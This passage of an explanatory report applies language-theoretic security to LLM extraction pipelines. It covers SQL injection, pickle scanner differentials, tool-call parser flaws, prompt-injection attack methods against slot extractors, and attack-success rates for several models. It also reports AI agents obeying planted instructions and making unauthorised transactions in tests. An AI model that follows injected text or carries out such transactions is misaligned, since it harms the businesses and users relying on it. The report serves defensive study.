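In the ordinary tree, a single node covers only the input "2". In the malicious tree, the input spans two branches, and any node that covers all of it also covers text the programmer wrote. The new OR makes the whole condition true for every row, so the database returns every customer's card numbers.

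The definition generalises this difference. Let q be the finished query and U the set of grammatical categories that the developer allows users to supply, such as numbers. Then q is an injection attack if

1. q has a valid parse tree, and
2. at least one piece of user input does not exactly fill the subtree under a single node whose category is in U.

The first condition leaves out queries that the database would reject anyway.

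The application in the example escaped its input by doubling each single quotation mark, so that nobody could end a quoted string early. This did not help because the card type is a number, and numbers in SQL are written without quotation marks, so an attacker had no quoted string to end.

Su and Wassermann built SqlCheck, a tool that applies the definition while an application runs. It puts invisible markers around each piece of user input, tracks them into the finished query, and parses the query with a grammar that allows markers only around a complete, permitted unit. In tests on real web applications using lists of known attacks and legitimate inputs, it made no errors and took about 3 milliseconds per query.

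### Why parameterised queries hold up

The defence that David C described, sending the command and the data separately, is called a *parameterised query*. The command goes first, with placeholders for the data:

uname = ? AND cardtype = ?

The database parses this text into a tree with AND at the top and two empty places below. When the values arrive, the database puts each one in its place without parsing it as SQL. If the attacker enters "2 OR T", the database treats the whole text as one value for the card type. It may reject that value as a bad number or try to convert it, but the value cannot add an OR because the tree is already fixed. In Poll's terms, the interface gives the user less expressive power and leaves less parsing to do at run time.

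The protection depends on the command text being constant. A developer who builds that text by joining strings can still create an injectable query, according to University of Maryland class notes on *Defining Code-injection Attacks*. The method also protects only the command's structure. An attacker who enters another customer's username will get that customer's cards from a well-formed query, unless the application takes the username from the login instead.

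Ray and Ligatti, in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), showed that the parse-tree definition misses some attacks and flags some harmless queries. An attacker could enter a complete function call, such as one that shuts something down. The call fills a single subtree, so it passes unless the developer excluded function calls from U. An application might also join a user-supplied file name and extension into one quoted string. Neither piece fills the string's node alone, so the definition counts the harmless query as an attack. Ray and Ligatti propose that user input should appear only inside finished values, such as numbers or quoted strings, that leave nothing to compute. Parameterised queries also meet this stricter test, because a placeholder takes only a value.

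More recent theory explains why injection affects so many languages. Alata and Gimenez study templates, which are commands with blanks for user input, and ask whether a blank can accept anything other than what the developer intended. They prove that every infinite regular language has templates that allow this. In such a language, some part of any long enough string can repeat, so a blank meant for one item of a list can also accept two. The same holds for any language that contains an infinite regular one, as most languages in practical use do.

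This result is compatible with the LangSec advice to keep formats as simple as possible, ideally regular, because the advice is about recognising a complete message, while the proof is about pasting a string into a template and parsing the result. A simple format makes messages easier to recognise but doesn't make the pasting safe. Alata and Gimenez suggest giving every grammar rule its own opening and closing marks, which secures a template with one blank. With two or more blanks, no infinite context-free language is secure, so they recommend limiting the size of messages or adding length fields.

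### A scanner and a loader that differ

Parser differentials remain easy to find in widely used software. In *PickleFuzzer*, Applegate and Kellas (2026) examined pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the saved object when loaded, and a malicious file can run any code on the user's machine. Python's documentation warns people never to load a pickle from an untrusted source. Many AI models nevertheless come in this format, and by March 2025 repositories with pickle models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 2.1 billion downloads a month.

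Hugging Face runs scanners that inspect these files and warn users about dangerous ones. Each scanner guards trusted code, and it works only if it interprets a file the same way the loader will. Python has two loaders, one written in Python and one in C, and a separate module that lists a file's instructions without running them. Every public scanner the researchers knew of relies on that module. No official specification defines which of the three is correct.

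Applegate and Kellas worked out a grammar for the format from the source code and used it to generate random valid files. They gave each file to all three programs and recorded whether any stopped with an error. For the two loaders, they also compared memory contents afterwards. They found 14 distinct discrepancies in two runs, one lasting a week and the other 12 hours. Thirteen appeared within the first six minutes of the first run, and the files that triggered them needed only one to five instructions.

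Four of the 14 discrepancies were critical to security. In each, the module that scanners use stopped with an error on a file that at least one loader accepted. The researchers used one of them, a difference in how the programs read a number, to build a file that ran system commands when loaded but raised no alert in a popular scanner. Other researchers had already found malicious models on Hugging Face that made scanners fail in a similar way. By publication, Python's developers had fixed three of the four critical discrepancies.

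A scanner that rejected every file on which it hit an error would have stopped all four, but it would also have rejected some harmless files. It would still miss a differential like the one in web certificates, where neither program reports an error.

It is also hard to know when the list of discrepancies is complete. The automated search found 14, and so did an experienced researcher who spent about 60 hours reading the source code, but only ten were the same. The search covered only well-formed files of moderate size and cannot prove that no others exist.

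### The field's design rules

In their work on LangSec, Momot and colleagues advise developers to define the input language as a grammar before creating a parser. The grammar should be deterministic context-free or simpler, and developers should use a well-tested tool to generate the parser from it. If two components must read the same message, both should use parsers generated from the same grammar. Each field should have one meaning. A message should show that an optional part is absent by omitting it or using a separate field, not by using a special value such as zero.

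At run time, the program should convert the message to its internal form and then, in a separate step, check the result against a complete schema before any other code uses it. Momot and colleagues recommend rejecting the whole message if it is faulty, because repairing it after the check may turn a harmless-looking string into a dangerous one. This contradicts the advice of the internet's early designers that programs should be liberal in what they accept. A developer who has to support a faulty sender should change the specification to allow its messages, so that reviewers can see what the program accepts.

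A message can undergo further checks after the parser accepts it. A well-formed message can still carry a false signature, for instance, and Momot and colleagues leave checks for such problems to the code that runs after the parser.

For data that goes on to another system, Poll adds that developers should replace strings with structured data wherever possible and use a programming language's types to keep different sorts of data apart. One type might hold web-page text that is safe to display, and another the raw text from a user. A function that displays pages would then accept only the safe type, and a program that passed it anything else would not compile. Google has applied this approach to its web applications, where only a small set of reviewed functions can create a value of the safe type.

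The burden of strict parsing at every boundary has discouraged developers from adopting it. At the field's 2026 workshop, Brady and Smith presented a method for deciding where a program needs a parser (LangSec 2026 abstracts). The method traces each value through the program and requires a new check only where a function has changed the value, since an unchanged value keeps the status it arrived with.

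## Do those findings apply when the parser is a language model?

The refund assistant's extractor is really two programs. A language model reads the email and writes a string, usually in JSON, a text format for named fields. An ordinary parser then reads that string and passes the slot values to the guardrail:

```
email → language model → string → ordinary parser → slot values → guardrail
```

For the corrupted refund email, the model's string might be:

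```
{"amount": 180, "days": 12, "returned": true}
```

The ordinary parser reads this string correctly, but two of the values are still false. LangSec's findings apply almost unchanged to the ordinary parser but are much harder to apply to the model.

### The ordinary parser

An attacker who can steer the model can also steer the string it writes for the ordinary parser, even though that string can look trustworthy because the developer chose the model. Von Hippel and Miyazono (2025), in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, base their case on two features of current AI systems, tool calls and *structured outputs* (model replies in a fixed format that software can read). They say developers tend to build the parsers for these replies bit by bit as demand arises, and run them alongside the main application without isolating them. A bug in the parser can then expose the whole server.

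To find out how common structured outputs and tool calls are, von Hippel and Miyazono asked Maitai, a company that hosts language models and routes requests to them, to analyse its customers' traffic. About 21.2% of requests involved structured outputs and 32.7% tool calls, with little overlap, so roughly half involved one or the other. These figures cover a single company's customers and are more than a year old. They also surveyed five founders of start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. Four used structured outputs or small special-purpose languages, and one had written a custom parser. Von Hippel and Miyazono call the survey anecdotal, and five answers are too few to establish how common either practice is.

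Published security flaws are better evidence. In vLLM, a program for running language models on a server, one tool-call parser passed arguments of an unrecognised type to Python's eval function, which runs text as code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), any logged-in user who got the model to put code into an argument could run that code on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) dates the advisory to August 2025. A year later, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-61539* (2026) described the same mistake in Xinference, a similar program. That flaw has the maximum severity score of 10, and attackers didn't need an account to exploit it. Both parsers could do far more computation than reading an argument requires, like the Elasticsearch queries that accepted scripts in a general-purpose language.

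Two other flaws fit LangSec's classes of error. Another vLLM parser looked for tool calls with a complicated nested search pattern, which an attacker could exploit to slow the service or make it unavailable (GitLab, *CVE-2025-48887*, 2025). LangChain, a framework for building agents, used a reserved key to mark its own saved objects but did not escape that key in ordinary data. It could therefore load a user's data as one of its own trusted objects (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-68664*, 2025). Cyata, which reported the flaw, noted that a prompt injection could influence some of the affected fields.

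The LangSec rules address all four flaws directly. They require a small, defined input language, a parser that recognises it and can do nothing else, and a single meaning for each field. Von Hippel and Miyazono add a requirement that suits models. When the parser rejects a string, it should return a clear error message so that the application can ask the model for a corrected string.

### The language model as a parser

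Von Hippel and Miyazono conclude that securing AI systems is inherently a LangSec problem, but their two main examples concern what happens after the model has written its output. The field has not settled the wider question; at the May 2026 workshop, the LangSec organisers asked a panel, "Can LangSec help AI?"

A recogniser needs a defined set of inputs to reject, and it is hard to say what would make a refund email invalid. Customers misspell words, change language halfway through and paste in old messages, and the shop wants to help all of them. The accepted language is therefore every string up to some maximum length. This language is regular, and a program that only checks length recognises it perfectly, but the program also accepts every attack within the limit. So LangSec's difficulty with natural language is not simply that it is too high in the Chomsky hierarchy.

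There is also no specification that determines which values an email contains, as the JSON standard and the shop's schema do for a valid string. A particular model with fixed settings maps each email to some output, but only the model's behavior defines that mapping, just as the behavior of Python's loaders defines the pickle format. A new version of the model may extract different values from the same email.

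The most important parser differential here is between the model and a careful person. Von Hippel and Miyazono describe the Rules File Backdoor, in which hidden characters in a configuration file led AI systems to generate malicious code. They reasonably call this a language-theoretic vulnerability, because the person and the model interpret the file differently. LangSec's usual remedy is to generate both parsers from one grammar, which isn't possible when one is a neural network and the other is a person. A developer can remove hidden characters, but the model and the person can still interpret the file differently in many other ways.

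The third thing missing is a parse tree. Su and Wassermann point out that the text "DROP TABLE employee" could be a database command or part of a quoted string, and that only the parse tree of the whole query shows which. A prompt that joins the shop's instructions to a customer's email has no such tree, so it has no node that could confine the email to being data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with three older problems: buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's text as code. It lists a structural fix for each of the older three and marks prompt injection "open".

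David C's objection to the comparison with SQL injection extends to the other two problems, whose fixes also enforced a distinction that the machine already made. Developers can mark the data in a prompt or train a model to give instructions priority, but in his view the underlying technology doesn't distinguish between data and instructions. Experiments by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) support him. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, they found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, even when its label gives a different source.

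*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) proves that a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way cannot guarantee perfect protection. The proof assumes that the two kinds of text have overlapping representations inside the model, which is much of what is in dispute. It also excludes systems in which outside code makes the decision, so it does not count against deterministic guardrails.

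David C would rather treat the model as a *confused deputy*, a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". One of his rules for limiting the damage is that a model reading a party's text should have only that party's privileges. By that rule, the refund assistant should trust a slot filled from a customer's email no more than the customer's own word. If a shop would not pay a refund on the statement "I have returned it", it should not pay one just because a model has converted that statement to *true*.

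Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, builds this pessimism into a mathematical model. LangSec assumes that the developer fixes the grammar and the attacker chooses the string. Dongol also lets the attacker choose the parser, the function that decides which content the model treats as an instruction. In one of the designs Dongol covers, a quarantined model only answers questions about untrusted text, much as an extractor does. An injection can then only corrupt an answer, but the attacker chooses how the answers depend on the text. Dongol's machine-checked theorems are about leaks of private data, so they do not cover an undeserved refund. But the assumption that the attacker chooses how the extractor's answers depend on the text carries over to refunds, and under it the refund policy guarantees only the $200 limit.

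Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not keep false data out of the slots. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that false data can reach a tool's arguments even when the agent follows no outside instruction. A customer who falsely writes "I posted it back last week" has not told the model to do anything, and neither has the employee who overstated their time in the job.

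### What the decidability theorem rules out

LangSec warns about undecidable input languages, and Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out when undecidability also prevents a program from perfectly policing a language model's text. They define a policy as a set of forbidden strings and a guard as a program that passes or blocks each output. An *exact* guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They assume that the model can produce every finite string, given a suitable prompt and random choices. Under that assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids.

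If an algorithm decides the policy, the guard can run it. Conversely, suppose that an exact guard exists and take any string. A program can search through prompts and random choices until it finds a combination that makes the model produce that string, and then run the guard to get its verdict. This procedure decides the policy for every string, so an undecidable policy cannot have an exact guard. Any guard for an undecidable policy must also be wrong about infinitely many strings, because if it were wrong about only finitely many, a list of exceptions would make it exact.

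| Policy | Can a program enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|
| Block text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| Block all false statements of arithmetic and no true ones | No |
| Block all programs that would perform a harmful action, and no others, by reading their code | No |
| Stop a running program just before a listed harmful action | Yes, if the monitor sees every action and can stop it |
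| Any fixed policy, for outputs up to a fixed length | Yes, in principle |

The last row limits the theorem's scope. Real systems cap the length of a model's output, so only finitely many strings are forbidden, and a complete list of them would be an exact guard. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular system with a length limit lacks an exact guard. But for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right list for every length, and the list might be far too long to use.

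It also doesn't set a minimum for the average error rate, because a guard can be wrong about infinitely many strings that almost never occur. But a low average error rate, like the extractor's 99% accuracy, doesn't limit how often an attacker succeeds. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least αsλ, where α is the share of uses by an attacker, s is the attacker's chance of success and λ is the smallest loss from a success. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs the shop $180, the shop loses at least 9 cents per request on average, or $9,000 over 100,000 requests, however well the guard handles ordinary customers. They recommend that anyone who bans outputs by their meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate and the expected use and attacker it assumes.

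Amer and colleagues also discuss David C's argument but are careful not to claim they have proved it. One of their theorems covers messages to a recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. An agent that can fall for a prompt injection is not such a recipient, so the theorem does not prove that prompt injection is impossible to prevent.

In any case, the refund assistant's problem is missing information, not undecidability. Its policy makes three simple comparisons, which any computer can decide, but the email doesn't determine the facts being compared. Two customers might send identical emails about identical purchases when only one of them has returned the item. A program that reads only the email must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. It could avoid this error by checking the shop's returns record, but not by using a better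 model or algorithm.

### Narrowing the language at the boundary

A developer can stop taking security-relevant values from free text. In the refund case, the customer could log in and choose an order from a menu of their own purchases. Code would then look up the price, the date and the return status. The page could keep a comment box, and a model could use the comments to draft a reply, as long as no rule used a value from that text.

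The input that matters is now one choice from a short list, and the server can reject everything else. LangSec's rules apply in full because the attacker's input reaches the slot without passing through a model. An attacker could still send a choice that was never on the list, so the server has to check each choice against the customer's own orders.

Restricting an agent makes it less flexible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes several ways of doing so and presents them as a trade-off between usefulness and security. A refund form loses little flexibility, although a customer with an unusual problem may need help from a member of staff. An assistant that summarises contracts or compares job applications has to read free text, but its developer can still keep values from that text out of the rules that authorise actions.

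When the sender is a program, a restricted message language can serve the same purpose as a form. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) presents one for agents that message each other. O'Connor argues that natural language is unsuitable because deciding whether an arbitrary message will cause harmful behaviour requires solving undecidable problems. This argument is fair for an agent that can run any code it receives, but it overstates the problem for an agent with a few fixed tools.

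CBCL keeps every message within the deterministic context-free languages, the class that LangSec recommends as an upper limit. A regular language would be simpler but could not handle messages nested inside other messages to any depth. CBCL has eight core message types, including "tell", "ask" and "reply". A simple message looks like this:

```
(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")
```

Agents can also define new message types while they run, in sets called *dialects*. A badly designed dialect could make the whole language too complex to check, so CBCL imposes three rules. A new message type cannot expand into itself, either directly or through other types. Each dialect must declare limits on its resource use, which cannot exceed 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and one second of checking. No dialect can redefine a core message type.

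These rules are not quite enough, because combining two deterministic context-free languages can produce a language that is not deterministic context-free. CBCL avoids this by requiring each dialect message to begin with a tag and the dialect's unique name, so the parser can select the right set of rules before it reads the rest.

O'Connor wrote 176 theorems in Lean, and a computer checked their proofs. The theorems show that the parser always finishes, that it accepts exactly the messages the grammar defines, and that adding a permitted dialect keeps the language within its class. A separate version for practical use, written in the programming language Rust, handles a simple message in under 400 nanoseconds. O'Connor tests this version against the proved parser but has not proved it correct.

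### What a well-formed message leaves open

A CBCL message can contain any sentence inside quotation marks. CBCL's own parser never confuses instructions with data, so O'Connor argues that the design addresses a weakness underlying prompt injection. But if the receiving agent passes the quoted sentence to a language model, the model may still follow an instruction in it. O'Connor says that CBCL's guarantees don't cover what agents do with a message.

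The restriction's place in the pipeline also matters, because the restriction can keep injected text away from the slots only if it applies to what the attacker writes. Suppose a shop has a model translate customers' emails into CBCL. Every message that reaches the guardrail will be well formed, but the attacker's text will already have influenced the model's translation. CBCL would then be an excellent ordinary parser that gets its input from an unreliable extractor.

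By design, CBCL's dialects cannot add up the lines of an invoice, compare a checksum with the fields it covers or confirm that a reply belongs to the same conversation as an earlier message. O'Connor leaves such checks to the application. A dialect's author can include worked examples, which a receiving agent can run to confirm that it expands messages as intended. The examples catch mismatched definitions, but CBCL still guarantees, in O'Connor's words, "syntactic safety but not semantic agreement".

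Truth is further out of reach. A shop could define a dialect for refunds and receive either of these messages:

```
(lang refunds (request :order 5512 :days 12 :returned true))
(lang refunds (request :order 5512 :days 74 :returned false))
```

Both are well formed, and no grammar can determine which one describes the purchase. The shop would have to look up order 5512 in its records. Once it does that, it doesn't need the customer's version of the date or the return status, so the dialect's designer can remove both fields. The customer could then send only an order number, with no way to state a false date.

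## How does injected text corrupt a slot, and how often does it work?

The refund assistant in the running example reads whole emails, not just order numbers, and a system that handles invoices or job applications has to read whole documents. Anyone who writes to such a system can corrupt a slot in several ways, some of which work even when the model reads the text correctly.

As before, x is the email, E(x) holds the extractor's values and w holds the true ones. Let t be the values a careful person would take from the email alone. If E(x) ≠ t, the extractor has misread the email, and if t ≠ w, the email is false or misleading. Either error can make the code approve a refund it should refuse, but a better extractor can reduce only the first.

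### What an attacker can do to a slot

In the running example, injected text put *a false value of the right type* into a slot. An ordinary lie about the purchase date would do the same even with a perfect extractor, because t would also be false.

A slot can also hold *a value from the wrong source*. Suppose the customer kept a $180 lamp bought 74 days ago and returned a $15 cable bought 12 days ago. The email describes both purchases and asks for "the refund". If the extractor takes the price from the lamp and the other two values from the cable, it outputs (180, 12, true), as in the earlier attack. Each value is correct for one of the purchases, but neither purchase fits all three. An attacker can word an email to encourage this mix-up, or paste in a sentence that resembles a note from the shop's returns desk so that the extractor records the customer's claim as the shop's.

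Sometimes the email leaves a fact out and *a default fills the missing slot*. A clerk who found no purchase date would ask for one, but a model may invent a value if the schema requires a number. If the programmer gave the slot a starting value of 0, the request passes the 30-day test because 0 is less than 30, so an attacker only has to leave the date out. Momot and colleagues had this danger in mind when they warned against giving special values such as zero a second meaning.

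An attacker can also make a value go missing. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) examines models that judge whether websites are phishing sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords. The attacker controls almost everything the model reads. Some attacks are meant to change the verdict, for instance by presenting the site as a training exercise. Others are meant to make the model refuse to answer or reply in a format the next program cannot read. If that program treats a missing verdict as "harmless", the phishing site gets through even though the model never called it safe. Koide and colleagues found that prompt injection worked in controlled tests, against existing detectors and on real phishing sites.

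Finally, the extractor may *obey an instruction as if it came from the operator*. The email might include text written like the shop's own guidance, such as a supposed policy on how to record items that are still in the post. A clerk would know that customers do not set the shop's policy, so t stays the same. An extractor that mistakes the text for guidance applies it, and E(x) changes. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, which helps to explain why this can work. One such instruction can affect every slot, whereas a false date affects only the date.

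### Attacks that contain no instruction

An attacker may only need to plant a value, such as a bank account number. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an agent that keeps information between requests. On Monday, a user asks it to fetch a supplier's invoice and remember the details. The invoice contains an account number that an attacker controls. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The agent carries out the right steps in the right order but pays the attacker.

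The invoice in the example also contains a malicious instruction, but the attack doesn't depend on it. Storing the number makes the attack harder to trace, because nothing in Tuesday's request is suspicious. Girrens and Wang therefore designed a defence that keeps a security label on each stored value.

In the notation above, E(x) = t, because the extractor copied the number on the invoice. The error is that t ≠ w, the supplier's real account number. Strictly speaking, this isn't prompt injection, because the model stays on its task. A filter that searches for instructions will find none, and training a model to ignore instructions in documents won't help.

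The refund assistant has this weakness whenever a customer lies about returning an item. It would have a worse one if it also took the account to refund from the email. Anyone who learned the number of another customer's eligible order could then ask for the refund to be sent to their own account, and all three values the rule checks would be true.

People may not notice a corrupted slot in time to correct it. Ahmad, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) point out that users tend to see only an agent's final response. An employee who reads "Refund approved: item returned" cannot tell whether the return status came from the warehouse or from the customer.

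### Access rules taken from a document

How often such attacks work is harder to establish, partly because most tests measure what an agent does, not which values it extracts. *TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured extraction on both honest and adversarial text. Its system converts written policies about who may do what, such as which staff may edit a patient's record, into a graph that access-control software can enforce. For each permission, the models have to extract a group of users, an operation and a type of resource, so the extracted values are rules, not claims about a single case.

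The system works in three phases. First, a model scores each sentence for ambiguity and rewrites the unclear ones. Next, a model classifies each sentence and extracts the values, and a group of models takes over when its confidence is low. Finally, a verifier checks the finished graph against the sentences to confirm that it covers all of them, that each entry has the right type, that no permission conflicts with a prohibition, that automatic responses are complete and that nothing appears twice.

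The researchers tested the system on 714 sentences without injected text, from four sets of documents covering health records, conference management and university course registration. It extracted between 97.3% and 99.6% of the sentences in each set exactly right.

They also tested the verifier by deliberately damaging finished graphs, for example by adding a permission that nobody had written or swapping one operation for another. The verifier caught 915 of 918 faults (99.7%). An earlier version had missed all 60 added permissions in two of the document sets. They fixed this by requiring every permission to record the sentence it came from, and the verifier then caught every added permission.

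The adversarial test added 24 sentences to the conference-management policy. Some openly stated an extra permission, some did so indirectly and some contained instructions to the model. The system produced the permission the attacker wanted in 16 cases (66.7%). In 19 cases (79.2%), it produced a well-formed entry, which the verifier accepts by construction, so at least three of those entries were not what the attacker wanted.

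The verifier compares the graph with the document, so it can detect a permission in a damaged graph that no sentence supports. It fails here because an attacker who can edit the document adds a sentence that supports the permission. The 99.7% figure applies to faults that arise after extraction, but the attacker adds these sentences before extraction.

The 66.7% figure is rough: even if the 24 sentences were a random sample of possible attacks, which they were not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 82%. Habib and colleagues don't name the model that read the adversarial sentences, and they report one total for all three kinds, so the successes can't be separated by kind. A model that extracts an openly stated permission has read the document correctly, so some of the 16 successes may have been accurate extractions of a false document. A model that was better at ignoring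 instructions would not have prevented those.

Two of their other results suggest an attacker could do a lot with wording alone. In one kind of fault, a permission that should cover a single field of a patient's record covers the whole record instead, including the password and security question. The verifier caught only 11 of 120 such faults, because the broader permission is well formed, has a source sentence and conflicts with nothing. The system can make this error on non-malicious text, and the researchers note that some phrasings make it more likely. A simple extra check for a more specific field named in the source sentence flagged 114 of the 120. It also flagged 2.3% to 5.3% of the correct permissions for an expert to review.

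The researchers also had a model reword honest sentences without changing their meaning, then ran a single extraction model on both versions. Accuracy fell by 14 to 19 percentage points across three document sets, counting any answer with the right meaning as correct. The full system's accuracy fell by 7.9 points on 38 sentences, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers conclude that their headline accuracy applies to the documents' original wording. It may therefore not hold for injected text, because the attacker chooses the wording.

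Habib and colleagues state that their system relies on documents being written in good faith. They expect an expert to review each permission alongside its source sentence before anyone enforces it. That is reasonable for a policy document that rarely changes, but a shop that had to review every refund email this way would gain little from an extractor.

### A malicious argument in valid JSON

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to the refund assistant's, in which a model writes the arguments of a tool call. The six tools included email, search and a calendar. Each prompt combined a harmless request with a tool's output, and the researchers had placed an argument of the attacker's choosing in that output, such as a recipient's email address. They counted an attack as successful if the model put that argument into its own call.

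They then repeated the test while altering the model's internal state. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents its position in the text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers gave the model the same commands in two roles, as instructions to carry out and as text to summarise. They averaged h for each role and took the difference. This gave them a direction, d, that points from "data" towards "instruction". At layer 24, they applied the following edit:

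h ← h − λ · max(0, ⟨h, d⟩ − μ) · d

Here ⟨h, d⟩ measures how far the state extends in the "instruction" direction, and μ is its average on harmless prompts. The edit leaves states at or below μ unchanged. With λ set to 32, it moves any state above μ to well below it, towards "data".

| Measure | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Model used the attacker's argument | 88.2% | 12.4% |
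| Model gave the correct argument when there was no attack | 92.5% | 91.2% |
| Output was valid JSON | 98.1% | 97.6% |

The last row matters most for a guardrail that reads JSON. The rate of malicious arguments changed by about 76 percentage points, while the rate of valid JSON changed by half a point. A check for valid JSON alone would have passed almost the same share of outputs from a model that usually gave the attacker's argument as from one that rarely did.

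The model was apparently Qwen-2.5-7B, the study's main model, which anyone can download. Yu and colleagues do not report how many prompts they used for this test, so readers can't judge how precise the percentages are.

The size of the effect suggests that the attack works largely by getting the model to treat text from a tool as an instruction. The researchers are more cautious, noting that a model's sensitivity to an edit doesn't establish how the unedited model makes its decision. They present the edit as a diagnostic tool and do not recommend it as a complete defence. It requires access to the model's internals, and it weakened when attackers disguised their text. In a separate test on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed edit of this type didn't reduce the success rate of attacks that adapted to it, which was 26.3% without the edit and 27.4% with it. The edit may also be of little use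 against a planted value. A false purchase date in an ordinary sentence is already data, so moving the model's state towards "data" probably wouldn't make it leave the date out.

### Attack rates for leading models

The strongest commercial models now resist injected instructions far better than Qwen-2.5-7B did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes results from the company's own indirect attacks and from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July.

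| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks, average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks, average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
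| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The two companies may have used different attacks and safeguards, so the table is a poor way to rank them against each other. Comparing each company's older and newer models is more reliable, and both companies improved greatly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds results for two related models on OpenAI's indirect attacks, 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. It cautions that such percentages are shares of attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach. Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1.

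The success rate of injection depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model whose system card appeared in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1%.

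These figures show that attempts are not independent. If each attempt had a separate 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a more than 94% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts and would almost certainly succeed within 200. The measured rate of 78.6% means that some scenarios withstood repeated attacks while others failed early. Astra's 8.5% could likewise mean that every scenario has a small chance of failing, or that about one in 12 fails nearly every time. The second possibility would be worse for a shop, because an attacker who found an email that worked could keep sending it until the shop changed its model or its code.

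A low rate on these tests is only weak evidence that a model will keep false values out of slots. Gray Swan's benchmark tests whether instructions hidden in outside content can redirect an agent towards harmful actions, such as stealing data or making an unauthorised payment. The refund extractor only writes three values, and the shop's own code allows the payment that follows. A model that resists every injected instruction can still copy a customer's lie into the return slot. The rates also don't account for any checks in code that a shop might run on the values afterwards.

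OpenAI also ran workplace tests that it made deliberately hard through ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests, even with a policy in its prompt about when to ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7.4%. The rates are probably lower in normal use, but they suggest that a leading model can still choose the wrong action or item when the situation is confusing, and an attacker can make an email confusing without giving any instructions.

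### Evidence from small open models

Much of the detailed evidence comes from models like Qwen-2.5-7B because researchers can only alter the internal state of a model they can download and run. This evidence shows that a model can produce valid JSON containing an attacker's value. Nothing in the leading models' results suggests that their formatting would reveal a successful attack.

An attack success rate measured on one model does not carry over to another. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and credits this for much of Astra's resistance, so an 88.2% success rate against Qwen-2.5-7B does not estimate the rate against Astra. Model size alone does not reliably predict the rate either. Yu and colleagues ran the same 480 prompts on six small models. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time on the smallest model, which has about 0.5 billion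 parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The rate rose to 47.0% at 7.6 billion parameters and fell to 42.5% at 14.8 billion, although they had to compress the largest model to run it. Llama-3.1-8B, slightly larger than the Qwen model with the highest rate, had the lowest rate of all six, at 27.1%.

Even for one model, the attack success rate depends heavily on the test. Attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded 31.2% of the time in one set of simulated office tasks, 34.6% in a set based on workplace chat, 46% on a set of short artificial prompts and 88.2% when the target was a tool's argument. To know its own risk, a shop would have to test its own extractor on its own slots, with emails written to deceive it.

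Small models are still relevant to some operators because extraction looks simple, and a business that processes thousands of emails a day has a reason to use a cheap model for it. Anand and colleagues found that small commercial models extracted values well enough in tests without an attacker. A company could therefore use one of the most resistant models available for its agent and a much weaker one to extract the values that its guardrail checks.

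## Which slot grammars limit what an attacker can do?

A developer who cannot make an extractor reliable can still restrict what it outputs. Each slot has a grammar that determines which strings the slot accepts as values. A yes-or-no slot accepts two strings, a slot for a number of days accepts a few hundred, and a comment slot accepts almost anything. A narrow grammar makes it much harder for an attacker to pass instructions through the slot to another model. It gives far less protection against false values, because a false value usually has the same form as a true one.

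### Constrained decoding, step by step

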